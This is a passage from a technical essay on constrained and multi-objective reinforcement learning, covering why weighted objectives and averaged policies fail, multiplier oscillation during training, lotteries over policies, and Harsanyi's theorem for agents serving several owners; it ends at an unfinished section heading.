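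Averaging the action probabilities gives a different result because it ignores how long each policy spends in a state. Only one of the lottery's three policies stays in region 1, and the lottery draws it with probability 1/6, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6. The same is true of region 2. A robot following this average spends 5/11 of its time at the base and 3/11 (about 27 percent) in each region, which is below the limit.

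Calvo-Fullana and colleagues overlook this difference when they remark that averaging all the policies the robot followed during a long run recovers an optimal policy, and that drawing actions from this average reproduces the run's long-run behaviour. Suppose the robot follows the three policies above for 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the run. The run meets the limits, but averaging the action probabilities gives the policy with 27 percent in each region. The remark is correct only if one averages the frequencies and then converts the result into a policy.

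### The front is convex, but almost all weights select its corners

For more than a decade, many researchers believed that the expected returns of stationary policies formed a non-convex set, even when the policies could choose actions at random. Weighted sums would then miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Lu and colleagues proved that the set is convex, and noted that this also follows from older work on state-action frequencies in constrained problems. Every point on the Pareto front is therefore optimal under some weights. Grand-Clément gives a short proof that the weights can all be positive, provided that every objective has the same transition probabilities. The theorem does not apply when a user requires deterministic policies, as Deep Sea Treasure showed.

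The theorem holds for the patrol but doesn't help. The three shares add up to 1, so the robot can't gain time in one place without losing it in another. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, and the front is a single flat face. All policies tie under equal weights, and any other weights select a corner or an edge of the face, but the robot needs a point in the middle.

Lu and colleagues use a two-state example to show that this problem is general. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50 percent chance of staying in its current state at each step, and the discount factor is 0.5. In the first state, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1). In the second, it chooses between (10, 1) and (5, 2). For an agent that starts in the first state, the expected return works out to 1.5 times its average reward in the first state plus 0.5 times its average reward in the second. There are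 four deterministic policies:

| Choice in first state | Choice in second state | Expected returns | Optimal when the first objective's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | at most 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | from 1/6 to 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | at least 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | never |

The front consists of two straight lines that join the first three policies. Every point between these corners needs a stochastic policy, but such policies are optimal at only two weights, 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose a designer wants (9.5, 5), the midpoint of the longer line. An agent can achieve it by tossing a fair coin in the first state and always choosing (10, 1) in the second. However, training should produce (6.5, 8) at a weight of 0.49 and (12.5, 2) at 0.51. At exactly 0.5, all points on the line tie, so the result depends on incidental details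 of the learning algorithm.

### Adding a bonus for randomness

Lu and colleagues fix this by rewarding the agent for acting randomly. At every step, they add α*f* to the reward for each objective, where *f* is a strongly concave function of the agent's action probabilities and α sets the size of the bonus. Strong concavity means that a blend of two different sets of probabilities always scores higher than the average of their scores. In practice, they use entropy, a measure of randomness that is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat parts of the front outward, so each setting of the weights has a single best point, and a small change in the weights moves that point only a little.

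In the two-state example, we can calculate the effect exactly because the agent's actions don't affect its next state. The table gives the expected returns, excluding the bonus.

| Weight on first objective | No bonus | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | (6.5, 8) | (8.4, 6.1) | (9.1, 5.2) |
| 0.50 | tie | (9.5, 5.0) | (9.2, 5.1) |
| 0.51 | (12.5, 2) | (10.6, 3.9) | (9.3, 4.9) |

The larger bonus makes the result much steadier, but it also makes the agent randomize in the second state, where randomizing doesn't help, so the agent falls slightly short of the front. At equal weights, its two returns add up to about 14.3 instead of 14.5.

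Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments. On four simulated robot-control tasks, their algorithm with the bonus scored higher than earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied less between runs than those of the closest competitor. In a separate test on one of the tasks, controlling a one-legged hopper, larger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but the largest lowered the final score.

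On the patrol, an entropy bonus of any size solves the original problem exactly. With equal weights, every policy earns the same ordinary reward, so only the bonus separates them, and flipping a fair coin earns the largest bonus because it has the highest possible entropy in every place. This is partly luck, because the owner wants equal shares. If the limits were 40 percent for one region and 30 percent for the other, the designer would have to search for weights that, together with the bonus, produce those shares.

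*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* also concludes that weights control stochastic policies poorly, and prefers Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a policy only by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. On the patrol, the ideal is the largest share of time each place could get if it were the only goal, which is 1/2 for the base and 1 for each region. Equal thirds fall short of these by 1/6, 2/3 and 2/3. With weights in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, the three weighted shortfalls are equal, and any other division of the time would make at least one of them larger. Chebyshev scalarization therefore selects equal thirds as the only division. As in Deep Sea Treasure, though, it does not rule out the lottery, which has the same expected shares as the fair coin.

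### How much chance an agent needs

A designer who dislikes randomness may want to confine it to a few states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) cites a textbook by Eitan Altman for the result that, with discounted returns and *n* constraints that can all be met together, there is always a best stationary policy that randomizes in at most *n* states.

Recent work on the shape of the front explains why so little randomization can be enough. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves for discounted returns that neighbouring corners almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. In the two-state example, each of the two lines joins policies that differ in only one choice. Li and colleagues' algorithm uses this to find the whole front. It solves one weighted problem to reach a first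 corner, then moves from corner to corner by changing one action at a time. Luo and Pappas prove the corresponding result for long-run averages. An agent needs to randomize in only one state to reach any point on an edge of the front. For points inside a face, it may need to randomize in as many states as there are objectives.

Luo and Pappas assume that under any stationary policy, the agent eventually circulates within the same set of states, wherever it starts. The patrol breaks this assumption because a robot whose policy is to stay in any region it enters can get stuck in either one. Another robot might shuttle between the base and region 1, but stay in region 2 if it ever got there. If it has even a tiny chance of going to region 2 at each visit to the base, it will eventually go there and stay. Its long-run shares of time in the base, region 1 and region 2 then jump from (1/2, 1/2,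 0) to (0, 0, 1).

Every stationary policy that gives the three places equal time must randomize in all three. If the robot goes from the base to region 1 with probability *p*, it must stay in region 1 with probability 1 − *p* and in region 2 with probability *p*. The fair coin is the case *p* = 1/2.

Discounting removes the need for the assumption, but a policy that randomizes very little may then behave oddly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot starts at the base. Each time it is at the base, it has about a 1 percent chance of going to region 1 for good, and otherwise it makes a trip to region 2 and back. This policy randomizes only at the base, and its expected discounted shares are all within a percentage point of a third, but in every run the robot ends up in region 1 permanently. The policy has the same fault as the lottery, because it balances the regions across runs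 and not within them.

Constrained problems are much harder to solve when policies can't be random. If stochastic policies are allowed, finding the best one is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But Szepesvári explains that even checking whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses constraints that an agent can meet only by visiting every state exactly once before returning to its starting point, and finding such a tour is a famously hard problem.

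### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

The patrol is also relevant to a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. If this is right, we should be able to restate any constrained problem with one reward.

Using the correct multipliers to merge the constraints into the main reward, then solving the merged problem, isn't enough to solve the original problem. The merged problem always has a deterministic solution, even when every deterministic policy fails the original. Szepesvári calls the argument that this method is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

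Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy earns the same on average, but only the uniformly random strategy gives the opponent no way to profit by switching strategies. In a constrained problem, the weights, or multipliers, act as the opponent. If the patrol robot stays in region 1, raising the weight on region 2 exposes its neglect of that region. Only a policy that meets the limits and spends a full third of its time at the base holds up under every change of the weights.

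Szepesvári's own example has two states, left and right, and in its simplest form only the first step counts. On the left, an agent can move, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, or stay, which earns nothing. On the right, it earns 1 on both. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left 80 percent of the time. Always moving breaks the constraint because the second reward averages −0.6, while never moving earns an average of only 0.2 on the main reward. Moving with probability 1/4 just meets the constraint and raises the main reward to 0.4. If the agent instead starts on the left 60 percent of the time, it should move with probability 2/3. The best probability of moving therefore depends on how often the agent starts on the right, where it earns the second reward that offsets the −1 from moving. In an ordinary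 problem with one reward, by contrast, some policy is best from every starting state.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. Similarly, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that no fixed reward for states and actions can, in general, express goals that are convex functions of the state-action frequencies. This wider class of problems includes constrained problems and learning by imitation.

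In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply by asking what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run. They prove that a reward for each step, with a suitable discount, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns timing.

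Constrained problems can violate *independence*, one of the standard axioms, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. In Bowling and colleagues' example, option A averages 0.5 on the main reward and 0 on a second reward that must not average below zero. Option B averages 1 and −1, which breaks the limit, so A is preferable. Mixing each option half and half with a safe option that scores (0, 1) gives averages of (0.25, 0.5) for A's mixture and (0.5, 0) for B's. Both mixtures meet the limit, and B's has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses.

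The patrol also violates independence if the limits apply to expected shares of time. Staying in region 1 is unacceptable, as is staying in region 2, and the owner may consider them equally bad. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to be just as bad. But the coin toss gives each region half the time on average, which meets both limits. No expected score can represent the preferences of an owner who accepts the coin toss, so the proof that a lottery can't beat its best member does not apply.

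Whether this counts against the hypothesis or against the owner's preferences depends on how much one trusts the independence axiom. An owner who cares about what happens on each patrol has strong reason to keep it, since a coin toss between two useless patrols can only produce a useless patrol. Such an owner can score each patrol by its actual shares, with a large penalty for any shortfall, and these preferences satisfy all four standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the score so far. These preferences violate the fifth axiom, because the value of another step in region 1 depends on how much time the robot has already spent there. The robot therefore needs a record of its time in each place, which the changing multipliers of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply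 in a compact form. With this record, it can follow the six-step cycle, which meets the limits on every long patrol without a coin toss.

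## A walking robot with a height limit: what constrained training ends up with

The correct multipliers for the patrol robot can be worked out by hand. On most tasks nobody knows them in advance, so the training algorithm adjusts them while the agent learns. This is the standard method for constrained problems, but it can stop with a bad policy. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. During a single training run, the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. An average of the two behaviours can meet the limit and still earn a fair reward. Constrained training can therefore produce the separate policies that a lottery would choose among, even when the designer wanted a single policy.

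### How training moves the multiplier

Training repeats two steps. The agent first improves its policy on a weighted sum, here the task reward minus λ times the robot's height. The algorithm then compares the height with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*h* − θ)),

where *h* is the average height under the current policy, θ is the limit and η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the height is below it, but never drops below zero. For a required minimum, as on the patrol, the sign of the correction is reversed.

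Suppose the robot has only two behaviours. Walking upright earns a reward of 1 at a height of 1, lying down earns 0 at a height of 0, and the height limit is 0.5. Walking then scores 1 − λ and lying down scores 0, so the robot should walk when λ is below 1 and lie down when it is above 1. With η = 0.2, each round of walking raises λ by 0.1 and each round of lying down lowers it by 0.1. Once λ reaches 0.95, the robot walks for a round and λ rises to 1.05. It then lies down for a round, λ returns to 0.95, and the cycle repeats, so the policy the designer gets depends on when training stops. Over each pair of rounds, the reward and the height both average 0.5, and no policy can do better in expectation under this limit.

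A good compromise can end the alternation, but only if it fits the limit. Suppose the robot can also walk on its knees, for a reward of 0.6 at a height of 0.5. Kneeling scores highest when λ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and it meets the limit exactly, so λ stops changing once it is in that range. If the designer lowers the limit to 0.4, kneeling slightly exceeds it. λ then rises to about 1.2, where kneeling and lying down tie, and the robot alternates again, with four rounds of kneeling for each round of lying down.

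### Why the two can circle

In practice a policy changes gradually, which smooths the swings but need not end them. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses *x* to make the product *xy* small, while the other chooses *y* to make it large. Here *x* stands for the policy and *y* for the multiplier. The game is in balance only at (0, 0), where neither player can gain by moving. If both players take small steps in whichever direction currently helps them, the updates are

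*x* ← *x* − η*y* and *y* ← *y* + η*x*.

The players start at (1, 0), and *y* rises because *x* is positive. Positive *y* then pushes *x* down through zero, negative *x* pushes *y* down through zero, and negative *y* pushes *x* back up. Each player responds to the other's current position, and by the time one reaches zero the other is far from it. Every step multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps and leaves the players 37 percent farther from (0, 0) than when it began.

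The average can still be right. Each change in *y* equals η times the current *x*, so the average of *x* over *K* steps is (*y*ₖ − *y*₀)/(η*K*), where *y*₀ and *y*ₖ are the first and last values of *y*. If *y* stays within fixed bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. In the unbounded game with a fixed step size, the averages do not settle, because the spiral eventually grows faster than *K*, although Moskovitz and colleagues state that they do. Constrained training can avoid this problem, since rewards are bounded and the algorithm can cap the multiplier. A standard theorem about games then guarantees that the averages, though not necessarily the final policy, approach the optimum for suitable step sizes.

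The average here is of state-action frequencies. Averaging action probabilities gives a different policy, as in the patrol example, and Moskovitz and colleagues note that averaging neural network parameters doesn't work either. The simplest way to get the average frequencies is to draw one of the training policies at random.

### What the walking robot learned

Researchers usually repeat training from several random starting points, known as seeds, and plot the mean result. For the walking robot, the mean curve looked stable, while a single run swung violently. Because the runs swing at different times, some robots are upright while others are on the ground, and the mean height hardly changes. The curve shows the expected result of picking a seed at random, so an owner could learn little from it about the one robot they would receive.

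The swings appeared at intermediate limits. With a very low or very high limit, one of the two goals dominates and training settles.

Moskovitz and colleagues propose an *optimistic gradient* as the remedy. Each player doubles the current gradient, which is the direction of fastest improvement, and subtracts the previous one. This estimates the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will repeat. In the *xy* game, the update for *x* becomes *x* ← *x* − η(2*y* − *y*′), where *y*′ is the previous value of *y*, and the update for *y* changes similarly. With η = 0.1, each turn around the balance point now ends about 27 percent closer to it. Both players have to use this method, because the two can keep cycling if only one does. In general, then, changing the multiplier's update isn't enough without also changing the policy's learning algorithm.

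Moskovitz and colleagues prove that with optimistic gradients the final policy converges to an optimal one, provided that training works directly on state-action frequencies. The proof does not extend to neural networks, so for those the evidence is experimental. On the height-limit task, the final agents from eight seeds gave these average results:

| Training method | Task reward | Amount over the limit | Weighted reward |
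|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adjusted multiplier | 360.6 | 5.5 | 354.5 |
| Fixed multiplier, averaged from the ordinary runs | 527.5 | 153.6 | 356.7 |
| Adjusted multiplier with damping | 462.6 | 49.0 | 408.1 |
| Optimistic gradients (ReLOAD) | 592.2 | 38.8 | 549.0 |

The optimistic agent learned to walk on its knees, a compromise the ordinary agent usually didn't find. The fixed multiplier did badly because, as in the patrol example, even well-chosen weights don't guarantee the right policy.

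But the last column is itself a weighted sum, which subtracts about 1.1 points of reward for each unit over the limit. The optimistic agent went over by much more than the ordinary one, but the penalty would have to be about 7 points per unit before the ordinary agent scored higher, so the optimistic agent is better over a wide range of penalties. The table doesn't show which agent is better for an owner who will not accept any violation.

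The same issue affects the other results. With a simulated arm under a speed constraint, the weighted reward rose from 436.9 to 938.1, but the average violation also rose, from 117.3 to 209.7. On an older set of tasks, whose designers had chosen limits extreme enough to avoid oscillation, the optimistic method had the highest weighted reward at all twelve settings of a pole-balancing task. At the easiest setting, it scored 867.6 against 859.2 for the best rival, but it exceeded the limit by 77.1 on average, while the rival exceeded it by 0.4. On the walking task from the same set, an ordinary adjusted multiplier with a different underlying learner beat the optimistic method at ten of twelve settings. The case for optimistic gradients is therefore strongest where training would otherwise oscillate.

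The benefit is easier to see in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. A constraint limits how long the agent may spend on the left side. Ordinary training alternated between an agent that caught the ball but stayed too long on the left and one that ignored balls falling there. The optimistic agent waited on the right until the last moment, then crossed over and caught the ball.

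### Keeping every policy

If only the average over training is reliable, one option is to keep that average. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) surveys this line of theory, from methods published in 2002 and 2012 with guarantees only in the limit of endless training to a 2020 method with a guarantee for the average over a finite number of rounds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), the goal is to find a lottery over policies whose expected measurements fall within a given convex set.

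Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, give an algorithm that learns such a lottery from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In each round, it

1. learns the best policy for the current multipliers;
2. estimates from the records how well that policy does on the main objective and on each constraint;
3. adds the policy to an equal-chance lottery over all policies so far;
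4. moves the multipliers towards the constraints that the latest policy broke.

The algorithm stops when the lottery's score under the multipliers that are worst for it nearly equals the best score any policy could get under the average multipliers so far. The number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the permitted gap between these scores, so halving the gap can quadruple the number of policies to store. Le and colleagues prove that, with enough data and some assumptions about it, the lottery's expected results are close to optimal and nearly within the limits.

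Another test of the algorithm used records of about 1,500 drives by a simulated racing car that sees only images of the track. The car had to drive fast while braking less and staying closer to the centre of the lane, with both limits set at 75 percent of the level of a car trained for speed alone. After some early rounds that broke the braking limit, the lottery met both limits and did about as well on the main objective as the car trained without them. A second method, which trained one policy for each of the algorithm's multiplier settings, also did well on the main objective but didn't keep to the limits acceptably. Its results were sensitive to small changes in the multipliers, as in the earlier two-state example.

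In a second test, an agent crossed a frozen lake and was allowed to fall into a hole on at most 10 percent of trips. The lottery met this limit throughout. This kind of limit suits a lottery because the agent either falls or doesn't on each trip, so a 10 percent limit can only apply to how often it falls. A limit on a car's braking is different because an owner may reasonably want each drive to be smooth, which a mixture of smooth and jerky drives does not provide.

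Le and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a single policy can pick the policy in the lottery with the best estimates. This works if training has at some point produced a policy that is a good compromise. But on the simplified walking task, the lottery contains only a policy that breaks the height limit and one that earns nothing.

### Adjusting the multipliers while the agent runs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take another approach on the patrol, treating the swings as part of the solution. They call their form of policy switching "state augmentation" because the multipliers become part of the state the policy depends on. The robot's best response to each multiplier setting doesn't depend on the required shares, so the owner can set or change those shares after training. During operation, the robot updates the multipliers after every fixed number of steps, using the rule above with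 the sign reversed.

The proof shows that the robot meets every requirement in the long run and that its expected average on the main objective is at most η*B*²/2 below the best possible value. Here η is the step size of the multipliers, and *B* bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its required level. A smaller η reduces this gap, but the robot then takes longer to correct a shortfall on a requirement. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, and that each stretch gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run results. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove a version without the second assumption, for suitably chosen stretches.

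Ordinary constrained training gives the same long-run averages if it never stops, but it reacts slowly. On the three-place patrol, the multiplier for region 1 passed the switching point after about 382,000 stretches of ten steps, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000 because the robot had to relearn the best response while the shortfall kept growing. With state augmentation, the robot had already learned that response and switched at once.

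In the larger test with four regions, the robot could move anywhere in a square and updated its multipliers at every step. Raising one region's multiplier sent the robot towards that region, and it spent little time outside the four. Every run met the requirements, but the required shares of time added up to only 50 percent. The experiment supports the guarantee about the limits, but it didn't test the guarantee about near-optimal reward because the task had no main objective.

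This approach suits requirements on long-run totals. On the simplified walking task, it would make the robot walk upright for a while and then lie down for a while, which meets a limit on average height but wouldn't help an owner whose robot has to fit under a low ceiling.

### Making the final policy settle

The remaining option is to change training so that the last policy is a good one. Optimistic gradients can do this, but Moskovitz and colleagues gave no general rate at which the last policy improves. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves rates for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier together.

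Their regularized method adds an entropy bonus to the policy's score, as in the previous section, and a small penalty that pulls the multiplier towards zero. The final policy comes within ε of the best reward, and within ε of meeting the constraint, after a number of rounds that grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. Their optimistic method needs far fewer rounds as ε shrinks, but its speed depends on constants that vary from problem to problem. Its proof also requires that a run can start in any state, which rules out a patrol robot that always starts from its base. With either method, a designer can train with a slightly stricter limit so that the final policy meets the original limit exactly, in expectation.

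In a small experiment, ordinary training kept oscillating, and its final policy broke the constraint. A method that damps the multiplier stopped the oscillation but earned much less reward. Both new methods, one regularized and one optimistic, met the constraint. The regularized method earned slightly less than the optimistic one because of the bonus it includes.

Later work has made such guarantees faster and more general. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also combines an entropy bonus with a pull on the multipliers. The bonus breaks ties between policies, so finding the right multipliers is enough to find the right policy. In the patrol example, this would automate the search for the weights needed when requirements are unequal.

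The amount of computation depends on how thoroughly the algorithm improves the policy between changes to the multipliers. If it nearly solves the weighted problem each time, the total work grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much work. A simpler version makes one policy update per multiplier update. If training starts from a good policy, its work grows as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much, compared with 64 times at a rate of 1/ε⁶. These results hold with several constraints and don't require that a run can start in any state. They cover tasks with finitely many states and actions, and larger tasks in which the policy has a simple form based on given features, but not deep networks in general.

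| Approach | What the operator must store | Within one run | What the proofs guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over training policies | Every policy in the lottery | The agent follows one policy throughout, which may break the limits | Nearly optimal reward and limits nearly met, on average over the draw |
| Multipliers that keep changing | One policy that takes the multipliers as input | The agent falls short for a while and then makes up for it | Limits met in every long run with probability 1, and nearly optimal average reward |
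| Final policy that settles | One policy | The outcome depends on chance in the policy and the task | Nearly optimal reward and limits nearly met, on average over runs |

Lu, Lin and colleagues object to lotteries because of the storage they need and because any policy drawn may seriously break the constraints. Training that converges to one final policy avoids both problems, but the constraints still apply only to averages over runs. The patrol policy in the previous section had nearly the right expected shares and still ended every run stuck in region 1. An entropy bonus discourages such policies, which randomize very little, but it does not limit what happens in any single run.

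### Limits on the cost of each run

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, change the constraint itself. They point out that a limit on average cost permits a policy that is overcautious most of the time and occasionally catastrophic. Their method instead limits the expected excess,

E[max(*C* − *b*, 0)],

where *C* is the total cost of a run and *b* is the budget. A run that stays within the budget counts as zero however cheap it is, so cheap runs can't offset expensive ones. If the expected excess must be zero, a lottery passes only if every policy it might draw passes by itself. In practice the method allows a small tolerance.

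The agent keeps a running total of its costs and uses it to choose actions, so it can become more careful as it nears the budget. Training starts this total at different values so that the agent learns to work with different budgets, and the owner can choose a budget afterwards.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared several versions on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour, with a cost budget of 25. They trained each version five times and ran each resulting agent for 1,000 episodes.

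| Version | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Limit on average cost, running total, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on excess cost, running total, varied budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limit on excess cost, running total, this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

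All four versions met the usual constraint by keeping the average cost below 25. The expected excess, which is the share of runs over budget multiplied by their average overshoot, was about 6.7 for the first version and 0.6 for the third. The second version received the same running total as the third but still went over budget more often than the first, so the improvement came from the new constraint and not from the extra information. In exchange, the third version earned about 9 percent less reward than the first, and the fourth earned 18 percent less.

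The method also works with separate limits. On a harder version of the task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the car a separate running total and multiplier for each of three kinds of cost. With a budget of 15 for each kind, the car earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 for the version with a single combined budget.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theory as a key limitation, and they leave open what optimality guarantees are possible for this kind of training. By contrast, methods that limit only averages now have proofs for the final policy, at least on simpler problems.

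## A robot with two owners who hold different beliefs

In the cases so far, a single owner or developer had several goals, but several people can also share an agent, and serving each of them is then a separate goal. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that supports giving such an agent one weighted objective. It is the strongest general argument for fixed weights, because it derives the weighted sum from conditions on rational choice instead of assuming it. But the theorem applies only if the people agree about probabilities. When two owners disagree, both may prefer a policy that in effect settles a bet between them, and an agent that applies fixed weights to each decision as it comes up can't carry out that policy.

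### The axioms of expected utility

Harsanyi's argument starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory deals with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, gives four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
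- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, also likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*, the axiom that limits on expected shares of time violated in the patrol example: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

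In *Probability in Ethics*, McCarthy explains independence with a biased coin. Suppose Alice prefers tea to coffee and has to order before the coin lands. She gets her order on heads and water on tails. Her choice makes no difference on tails, and tea is better on heads, so she should still order tea.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if it gave every outcome a number, its *utility*, and always preferred the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose Alice's utility is 0 for no cake and 30 for a whole cake. If she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-thirds chance of a whole one, half a cake has a utility of 20. The 0 and the 30 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Any other two numbers would represent her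 preferences equally well, as long as the whole cake gets the higher one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Now suppose that a robot acts for both Alice and Bob. The theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) has three premises:

1. Alice's preferences and Bob's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. The preferences that the robot acts on also satisfy them.
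3. Whenever Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot.

It follows that the robot's utility function has the form

*u*ᵣ = *c*₀ + *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are Alice's and Bob's utilities and the *c*s are fixed numbers. The constant *c*₀ never affects a choice, so the robot maximizes a weighted sum.

We can see why by plotting each lottery as a point in three dimensions, with Alice's and Bob's expected utilities giving its horizontal position and the robot's expected utility giving its height. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points, so all the points together form a convex set. By the third premise, lotteries with the same horizontal position have the same height, so the points form a surface. The height of a mixture is the average of the two lotteries' heights, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture.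 Only a flat surface has this property, and the formula above is the equation of one.

De Meyer and Mongin (1994) prove a general version of this argument in *A Note on Affine Aggregation*. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call Harsanyi's own proof faulty and offer an alternative, and *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* proves the result without some of his implicit assumptions.

The three premises alone don't guarantee that the weights are positive. As Hänni notes, a robot that tried to minimize the sum of its owners' utilities would also satisfy them. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, rule this out by requiring the robot to like one lottery at least as much as another whenever both owners do. The surface then can't slope downwards as either owner's utility rises, so neither weight can be negative.

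The result is strong because its premises are weak. The third is close to the minimum requirement for a robot that serves only its owners, and the others require only consistency. The result also largely rules out valuing chance for its own sake. If the owners have equal weights and each values a whole cake at 30, the robot must be indifferent between giving Alice the cake and tossing a coin for it. Critics who find that unfair to Bob usually reject the independence axiom for group decisions.

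### What the weights mean

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but someone still has to choose them. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utility scales each run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and the robot's runs from 0 when both get their worst to 1 when both get their best. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows that Alice's weight is then the robot's utility for the outcome in which she gets her best and Bob gets his worst, so setting her weight requires judging directly how good that outcome is.

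Weights also have no meaning until we fix the scales on which the owners' utilities are measured. Suppose Alice and Bob both value no cake, half a cake and a whole cake at 0, 20 and 30. With weights of 1 and 1, splitting a cake scores 40 and giving it all to one owner scores 30, so the robot splits it. If we instead measure Alice's utility in units ten times as large, her values become 0, 2 and 3. Her preferences are the same, but with the same weights, splitting now scores 22 and giving Bob everything scores 30, so the robot gives Bob the whole cake.

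McCarthy reaches equal weights on a common scale by adding two premises, that we can compare how well off different people are and that the result is just as good if two people swap places (impartiality). Such comparisons are difficult to make in practice. A simpler convention is to rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) cites a result by Brandl that leads to a sum of utilities rescaled this way. But with this convention, an owner who would quite like some cake counts for as much as an owner who is starving.

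Philosophers also disagree about whether these utilities measure how well a person's life goes, and so whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. McCarthy thinks the answer matters little, because the theorem ranks the options the same way whatever we call the utilities.

### Choosing a policy by lot

The theorem's definition of a lottery includes probabilities that everyone shares, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that the theorem lets people differ in their preferences but not in their beliefs. Yet people often disagree about facts. Nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, for example, but they argue about how to get them.

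Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what a shared agent should do when its owners' beliefs differ. They require only that the agent's policy be Pareto optimal when each owner judges it by their own beliefs. They don't assume that the agent's own preferences satisfy the axioms.

Critch and Russell assume that the agent can use any policy lottery. In an earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), the agent generates the random numbers it needs before any input arrives. Each owner's expected utility from a lottery is then an average over the policies in it. Alice and Bob must agree on the odds of the draw, though they may disagree about everything else.

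As with expected returns, lotteries make the attainable pairs of expected utilities a convex set. For any Pareto-optimal policy, the pairs that would be better for both owners also form a convex set. The two sets don't overlap, so a straight line through the policy's own pair separates them. The line's slope gives two nonnegative weights under which no other policy has a higher weighted sum. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. *A fungibility theorem* presents the same result and contrasts it with Harsanyi's, which assumes that the group has a utility function.

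Critch and Russell also state the converse, that any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto optimal, but this requires both weights to be positive. If Bob's weight is zero, a robot that does only Alice's chores can score the same as one that also does Bob's.

The lottery is mainly used in the proof. With fixed weights, a lottery over policies can score no higher than the best policy in it, so the robot needs to randomize only if its owners want a compromise between two tied policies.

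### A bet on the colour of a cake

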